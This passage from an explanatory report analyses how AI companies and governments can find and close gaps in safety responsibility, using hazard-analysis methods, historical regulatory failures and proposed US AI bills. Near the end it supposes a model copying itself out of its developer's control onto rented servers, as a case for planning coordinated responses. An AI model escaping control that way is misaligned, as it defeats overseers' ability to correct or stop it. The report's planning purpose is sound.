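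Combining several companies' documents could hide a gap if one company's published control covered something missing from another's documents. It could also create a gap if controls from different companies did not fit together. Other analysts might have drawn the boundaries differently and found different hazards. Language models suggested many of the scenarios and sorted them, which may have influenced which ones the researchers considered. The researchers did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each might occur or how much harm it would do. A manager would still have to decide which of the 35 types of scenario to work on first.

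They ran the methods in parallel but suggest that future analysts start with STECA, so that STPA can fill the gaps in the plan, and finish with FRAM. To catch gradual loosening, they recommend that developers regularly record figures such as the number and age of exceptions to agents' permissions. Developers could publish the totals and show an auditor the details in confidence.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also tried STPA on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* turns the method into a set of prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system, and illustrates them with an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They limited this first version to a simple control system, so it does not fully cover systems with several AI agents or no single controller, where gaps between teams may be more likely.

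### Five teams and a web search

Without doing a full analysis, a company could start by asking each team what it has decided, which facts that decision relies on, who supplies them, what would make them out of date, and who must act when that happens. These questions combine STPA's check for outdated process models with STECA's check for missing roles.

Here is how the table might have looked at the invented company just before the launch of web search, with a monitoring team and a copyright team added to the original three:

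| Team | Decision | Fact it assumes | Who supplies it | What makes it stale | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model gives amateur hackers little help | The model has no web access | *Empty* | A tool that provides recent information | *Empty* |
| Safeguards | Light filters are enough | The model gives amateur hackers little help | Evaluation team | A worse test result | Safeguards team |
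| Monitoring | Staff review only accounts that the filters flag repeatedly | The filters catch most serious misuse | Safeguards team | A change to the filters | Monitoring team |
| Copyright | Answers need no check for copying from new articles | The model draws only on its training data | *Empty* | A new source of text | *Empty* |
| Product | Web search can launch | The earlier safety assessment still applies | *Empty* | Adding web search | *Empty* |

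Six of the 25 cells to the right of the teams' names are empty. Two of them are in the first row, because nobody has to tell the evaluation team that web search has made its fact stale, and nobody has to order a new test. Without a new test, there is no worse result to alert the safeguards team, so the filters stay as they are and the monitoring team has no reason to review its own decision. This happens even though the safeguards and monitoring rows are complete.

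The product team's row is the hardest to write. Its checklist covered only speed and privacy, so the team would probably have named those two if asked for its assumptions. An outsider would have had to ask what else must be true for the launch to be safe, because the row would otherwise have looked complete.

To fill the gaps, the company could require the product team to send the evaluation and copyright teams a list of the model's tools before every launch. The evaluation team would have to retest the model if the list had changed, and the copyright team to check how the product quotes web pages. A release manager would confirm that the safety assessment covers the new product and could hold the launch until it did, which the evaluation team can't do.

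Suppose the company accepts a product if it can complete no more than 10% of a set of 40 hacking tasks. The new test might give these results:

| Version | Tasks completed | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, light filters | 2 of 40 | 5% | Release |
| Search, light filters | 14 of 40 | 35% | Hold |
| Search, stronger filters | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | Release, or test further |

If the cells had stayed empty, the company would have launched the version in the middle row while relying on the result in the top row. Once they are filled, it holds the launch, strengthens the filters and tests again. The final result still isn't conclusive, because a product that could complete 12% of such tasks in the long run would complete three or fewer out of 40 about 28% of the time. A cautious release manager would therefore ask for more tests.

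If the new test had shown that search made little difference, the company could have launched with light filters after a short delay. The table would also help the company follow the Code's rule on reassessing deliberate changes, by listing who would notice an important change.

### Do the newer methods find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they describe, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook does not give the figures, so other researchers' tests are stronger evidence.

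Abdulkhaleq and Wagner at the University of Stuttgart ran one of the few controlled experiments, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once to identify software safety requirements, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

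| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The top row is weaker evidence than it appears. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall", which normally means the share of real problems found. But they had no complete list of real problems, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The averages add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found by two methods was counted twice in that total. If so, the row compares only the lengths of the lists. The share of different types is more informative, and by that measure STPA was far ahead of fault trees but only a little ahead of FMEA.

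STPA also took longest, contrary to the claim that it takes fewer resources. Per hour of work, students using it produced about 23% of the reported requirements, against 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees, so most of its lead over FMEA came from the extra time. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more with longer ones, and experienced analysts would probably have worked faster. Each average comes from only three group reports.

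*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) did count false alarms. It compared the risks found by four newer methods, including STPA and FRAM, with a benchmark list of risks in an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA's result may be due to the analyst's skill. The study also can't show whether STPA beats a fault tree, because it tested only newer methods.

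Another problem is that analysts who know how an accident happened find its cause easily. A blind test avoids this. In *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, Thomas (2018) describes a blind test on the control system for a pump that supplies water to a nuclear reactor. The system had gone wrong in service although no component had failed. Analysts using STPA identified the problem, which involved a command to open a valve further when the turbine driving the pump was already too fast. This is impressive, but it is a single case reported by one of the method's developers, and he does not say in his slides how many other problems the analysts listed.

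Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, report that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff in a series of seminars and workshops also found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. A review by Teikari for the Finnish research centre VTT likewise found that, in some systems, STPA had caught faults that older methods had overlooked.

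Overall, this evidence favours STPA for finding problems between parts that each work, though by a smaller and less certain margin than its developers claim. Fault trees are still useful for calculating how likely known failures are to combine. Almost all the evidence comes from outside AI. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and FMEA because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same developer, so their study cannot show that the newer methods found more.

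### Disagreement and cost

Two competent analysts can study the same system and return different lists. Even when the same people repeated an STPA analysis later, their results matched the earlier ones only weakly to moderately. Some of the early successes may therefore reflect the analysts' skill. Thomas (2013) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, that analysts had until then applied STPA "ad-hoc", without rigorous procedures.

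Combining several people's analyses helps find gaps. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, found that a related method was highly valid when participants' analyses were pooled. If three analysts each spot half of the hazards and their omissions are unrelated, together they will spot 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Pooling also combines their false alarms, and it helps less if the analysts tend to miss the same things, as colleagues with the same training might. A company would therefore do better to include someone from each side of an interface than three people from the evaluation team.

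STPA takes time to learn. A full training class lasts 80 hours, according to Thomas and colleagues, who also recommend an experienced facilitator. Training one person from each of five teams would take 400 hours of staff time, or about ten working weeks. Regulators would need training too. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that they had no adequate criteria for judging whether an STPA was good or whether the people who did it were competent.

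Fixing the flaws that analysts find can take longer than finding them. Kim, citing a 2006 account by Pereira and colleagues, describes how two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile-defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. Such a delay is worth it if it prevents an accidental launch, but an AI company that releases a new model every few months will be reluctant to accept it for a minor feature. The company could do the full analysis only for major releases and use the five-team table for smaller changes, checking only the facts that each change would make out of date.

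A company could check whether the work is worthwhile by comparing the causes that analysts predict with the hazards that people report over a system's lifetime, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests. AI products change so often that a company could collect dozens of comparisons in a year if it dated each prediction and recorded the false alarms. It could also run blind tests on its own past failures. Anthropic, for example, could give analysts the design of the Claude Code feature that cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, without mentioning the bug, and see whether STPA, a fault tree or an ordinary code review leads them to it.

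## Would one owner be safer than many?

Someone still has to close a gap after it is found. At the invented company, that meant delaying the launch of web search. Companies and governments can assign this responsibility in several ways. British and American experience suggests that a risk to the whole system needs an owner who has the power to act on it and no strong reason to ignore it.

### Six remedies

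The simplest remedy is to make one executive accountable for managing the risks that cross team boundaries, with the authority to delay a release. The executive also settles disputes between teams about whose job something is.

An integration team has members from each workstream and studies how the workstreams' results fit together. The coordinating chair whom the AI Office planned but never appointed would have done similar work for the Code. Such a team can simplify communication, because eight workstreams need 28 links to deal with one another directly but only eight if they all report to the team instead. If they do both, the company has 36 links to maintain.

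Under written agreements, each pair of teams records what one supplies to the other and who must report any change to it. These agreements are similar to the contracts between safety-case modules.

Deliberate overlap gives two groups responsibility for the same question. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore divide overlapping military forces into four types: true redundancy, expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and mission overlap. At an AI company, two teams that run the same hacking test would be true redundancy. Two teams that look for the same danger by different methods would be closer to portfolio diversification, and they are less likely to share a blind spot.

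In a final review, people who did not build the product examine the finished version, with all its tools and filters, shortly before release. They can find a bad combination that nobody thought to list, but only at the stage when a delay is most disruptive.

A government can give a regulator the duty to watch the whole industry. The regulator can then compare several companies' models, which no company can do from the inside.

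| Remedy | Gaps it addresses best | Gaps it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Risks no one owns | Problems that nobody reports to her |
| Integration team | Combined risks; safeguards with a shared weakness | Unowned risks, if the team cannot stop a release |
| Written agreements | Conflicting assumptions; information not passed on; missed changes | Interfaces nobody has noticed; dangers that involve three or more teams |
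| Deliberate overlap | One group's mistakes | Unowned risks, if each group waits for the other |
| Final review | Conflicting assumptions and bad combinations in the finished product | Changes made after the review |
| Regulator for the whole | Risks that build up across companies | Daily changes inside a company |

### Britain before 2008

In 1997 the British government moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to a new regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). A memorandum divided the work. The Bank looked after the stability of the financial system, the FSA supervised individual firms, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and the overall structure. The three also had a standing committee to discuss problems. Britain had therefore already tried two remedies, a written agreement and a forum for coordination.

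In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets until those markets froze. In *The Run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) found that the three responsible authorities, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, did not appear to have a clear leadership structure. The committee recommended a new deputy governor at the Bank to take charge of financial stability.

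Adair Turner, who became chairman of the FSA in 2008, explained in *The Turner Review* (2009) how risk to the whole system had gone unmanaged. The Bank had analysed such risks, but it concentrated on inflation and its analysis led to no action. The FSA had powers over banks but focused on individual ones. A supervisor looking at one bank may find its borrowing manageable and not notice that many others depend on the same lenders. Paul Tucker of the Bank had called the problem "underlap", as opposed to overlap, and Turner adopted the word.

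The Treasury concluded in *A New Approach to Financial Regulation* (2010) that no single institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to oversee the whole system. The memorandum had made the Bank the nominal owner of the risk to stability, but the Bank could not manage that risk because it lacked the authority and tools.

These accounts come from people with interests of their own. The ministers responsible for the 2010 paper included Conservatives who had promised in opposition to abolish the FSA. The run on Northern Rock also had a simpler cause. The FSA was clearly responsible for supervising the bank, and the Treasury Committee found that it had done the job badly. Ireland had put its central bank and financial regulator in one institution in 2003, yet its banking collapse did more damage relative to its economy than Britain's did.

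Parliament's solution, in force since April 2013, was a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank. The committee must look for risks to the whole system and can order other regulators to use certain tools. Parliament also split the FSA into one regulator for the soundness of banks and large insurers and another for how firms treat customers and markets. Britain thus created a single owner for system-wide risk while dividing the specialist work more finely.

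The new arrangement still left pension schemes under a separate regulator with no remit for financial stability. In September 2022, a fall in the price of British government bonds forced pension funds that had invested with borrowed money to sell bonds, which pushed the price down further. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the fall. Its Financial Policy Committee had examined this kind of borrowing in 2018 but did not supervise the schemes. In March 2023 the committee recommended giving the pensions regulator a remit for financial stability.

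### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service had the opposite problem. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's income from drilling and regulated drilling safety. Because it did all three jobs, no information had to pass between agencies. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped.

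*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, found that the agency's incentive to promote drilling had conflicted from the start with its duty to make drilling safe, and that revenue became its dominant aim. Its rules did not require the pressure test whose results the crew misread before the explosion. The Interior Department split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The commission also wanted to give the head of the safety regulator a fixed term, to protect the regulator from political pressure.

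Britain had already drawn the same lesson from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

Conflicting aims were only part of what went wrong in the Gulf. An Interior Department review in 2010 found that the region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. An independent agency with so few inspectors would also have struggled. The commission blamed the blowout itself mainly on poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had also failed to share important information with one another. Separation did not solve all the regulator's problems either. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing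 weaknesses in its oversight.

The British and American cases can be reconciled. Nobody in Britain had both the duty and the power to deal with a risk to the whole system, while somebody in the United States had both but also had a reason to neglect the risk.

The second problem is the more likely one at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the chief executive has a leading role in release decisions and also answers for revenue. A company could leave the chief executive responsible for the whole safety regime but let a board committee, or an officer outside the product business, stop a release. Product managers could not overrule that decision, and the chief executive would still have to look for risks that cross team boundaries.

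### Landau and Sagan on duplication

In 1969 the political scientist Landau challenged the view, common among people who favour a single owner, that overlapping responsibilities are waste. He began with a flight on which the airliner's rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau argued that such redundancy makes airliners reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) uses transistors to explain the economics. An engineer can spend a great deal trying to make each transistor perfect, but adding spares usually costs much less.

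Landau thought that government offices could benefit in the same way. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," "error could not be detected". For example, if only one team measures a model's hacking ability, there is no second result that could reveal a mistake.

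As with independent safeguards, the arithmetic looks attractive. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of serious problems would both miss only 4%.

Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), argued that more protection can make people less safe. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. He described three ways extra protection could backfire. A hidden common cause may make every layer of protection fail, people may take less care because they know others share the task, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected.

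Each extra guard is also another person who might help an attacker. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one among ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 20 guards it is about 18%. An AI company faces the same problem when it gives more outside groups copies of an unreleased model, because each copy could leak.

Suppose two reviewers are less careful because they know about each other, and each misses 45% of problems instead of 20%. If their mistakes are independent, about 20% of problems (0.45 × 0.45) get past both, the same as with one careful reviewer. Overlap would then do harm only if each reviewer's miss rate more than doubled. If they tend to miss the same problems, a smaller increase is enough to cancel the benefit.

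Landau's reliability argument leaves out how agencies react to one another. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to model a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Extra agencies can help when their aims differ from the politician's, but they help less if even one agency's aims are already close to hers. A second evaluator should therefore be most valuable when the first has a reason to approve the product, as a developer's own staff often do.

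Overlap can also be useful when no hierarchy could supervise everything. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* describes Carl Friedrich's 1940 argument that government had become too large and complex for a clear chain of command to ensure responsible behaviour. His opponents preferred a clear hierarchy with substantial penalties for misconduct. Friedrich's argument has some force for advanced AI, since no minister or chief executive can check every test. But a company that adds a second evaluator should still say who must act when either evaluator raises an alarm.

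### The costs of a central owner

A central owner can suddenly become a bottleneck. Suppose an executive can review 50 product changes a week, and 40 arrive each week at random times. Under a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(50 − 40) of a week, or half a working day. If 48 arrive each week, the average rises to 1/(50 − 48) of a week, or two and a half working days. A 20% increase in work makes decisions take five times as long. Product teams would then be tempted to describe a change as too minor to need the executive's approval.

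Her expertise would also be shallow. She would depend on specialists' summaries in fields from virology to network security, so she could miss a problem they left out. If she misjudged a risk or was away during an emergency, the company would need a deputy with the same authority. An integration team is another possible point of failure, because the other teams may stop talking to one another once it exists.

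Full decentralisation has problems too. For *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. They interviewed staff and examined documents about AI systems for tasks such as recommending products and forecasting sales. The company had issued a charter of AI principles that applied to every unit but was still developing a central way to check compliance.

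Units interpreted the guidance differently. Some included fairness measures in their tests, while others measured only performance. Often there was no single route for reporting a high-risk project, and units could deal with an incident themselves without telling the rest of the group. Managers therefore had a limited view of the group's total risk. This limited view matters more because the group had helped develop over half of the AI systems its units used, so the same fault could appear in several units that did not know about one another.

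Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend a mixed arrangement. The centre would set minimum standards, define responsibilities and provide shared tools, while each unit would monitor its own systems and report incidents. They advise central managers to put "visibility over control", which means knowing where the company uses AI and who evaluates it, without approving every step. Projects then don't have to wait for an executive's approval at each stage. But the centre still needs some way to stop a dangerous project, unlike the Bank of England before 2008, which could see risks but had little power to act on them.

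The study is useful evidence that information gets lost between business units, but it did not measure whether this caused any harm or test the recommended arrangement. Five of its nine authors worked at the luxury group LVMH, so they knew the organisation well but may have found some criticisms awkward to publish. A poor sales forecast is also much less dangerous than the risks that AI safety frameworks cover.

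Governments can use a similar mixture. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012), two American law professors, argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that Congress often gives several agencies related duties and that merging them is rarely practical. They examined ways to make shared duties work:

- One agency must consult another before it acts.
- Agencies sign agreements about who does what.
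- Agencies write a rule together, as the US environmental and road-safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy in 2010.
- The White House coordinates them and helps settle disagreements.

These tools preserve each agency's expertise and expose conflicting assumptions. A duty to consult might have been enough for pensions in Britain if the pensions regulator had also had a duty to respond to warnings about financial stability. But coordination works best when each necessary power already belongs to some agency. Britain's 1997 memorandum was the kind of agreement that Freeman and Rossi describe, and it gave the Bank no tools.

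### The American bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed putting much of the responsibility for advanced AI in one place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three main bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

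| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What must a model satisfy? | Government safety standards | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving one body the duty, information and power to manage a risk. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The other two bills separate testing from the final decision. This adds an interface, because the regulator must rely on another organisation's report, but it also gives the regulator a judgement from outside government.

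A verifier's independence depends partly on who hires it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier themselves. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, although the threat of losing its licence gives it a reason to be strict. Government evaluators inside companies don't depend on a client, but they may still come to see problems as their colleagues do. Rotating them between companies would help.

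Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that he wants "truly independent monitors" to work inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Companies would then have less control over which information reaches the people who judge them.

A central regulator could also have too few staff. One policy blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, oversee evaluations. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that this requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep pace with every major release. It added that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. The June draft would have authorised $100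 million a year for CAISI, compared with its $15 million budget at the time, according to *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

Under the same draft, CAISI would work with the Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and others. A central regulator would therefore still have to coordinate with many other bodies. It would need written agreements about, for example, who passes on intelligence that criminals are using a model to plan attacks.

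Other bills would give similar powers to different departments. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan proposal, prompted by the Hugging Face breach, to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. An earlier Senate bill would have put mandatory testing under the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress gave emergency powers to both Commerce and Homeland Security, it would need a rule for cases where one approves a model and the other orders it shut down. Without that rule, a company could receive conflicting instructions, as the aircraft crews over Germany did.

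Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would create a conflict of interest like the one that ruined the Minerals Management Service, because the department's main purpose is to promote American business. Unlike the Service, the new regulator would not collect a share of companies' income. But a Commerce Secretary under pressure to help American companies compete with China would still have a reason to approve a doubtful model. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator's head a fixed term, as the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended for offshore safety.

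The three bills also leave room for state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That version would have given companies a single set of rules. The newer bills follow Landau's logic, because a state could catch a danger the federal regulator missed. However, companies may have to report the same incident in several ways.

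Timing creates another gap. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin almost immediately, but most of the Act's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would lack much of the testing system needed to identify dangerous models.

### Coordination among developers

Even a strong regulator may struggle with a danger that several companies contribute to, because it could judge each company's model separately and reasonably approve them all. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could partly address this by requiring companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. If it set the same limits for every developer, none would fall behind a rival by complying.

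Responses to an emergency also need coordination. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have planned how to prevent disasters but not how to act together when prevention fails. Their policies lack plans for mixed cases, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory. Another example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the escape is.

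Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each say in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.

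Suppose a model escapes onto rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut them down, the cloud provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to ask the developer for advice first. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave all three waiting for one another. The authority could spot this by reading the plans before any model escaped.

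Other industries already have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. Mengesha acknowledges that these arrangements took decades to build and that AI incidents are harder to classify.

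The registry would give somebody the job of finding gaps between organisations, but not necessarily the power to close them. Mengesha would rely partly on incentives. A company with a good plan might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and it could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when a trigger it had set itself was met. The bond would penalise empty promises, but companies could choose triggers that are hard to meet, so the independent panel would have to judge the triggers as well as the plans.

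Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI companies could learn from a registry how their rivals would respond to a warning, but not how close a disaster was.
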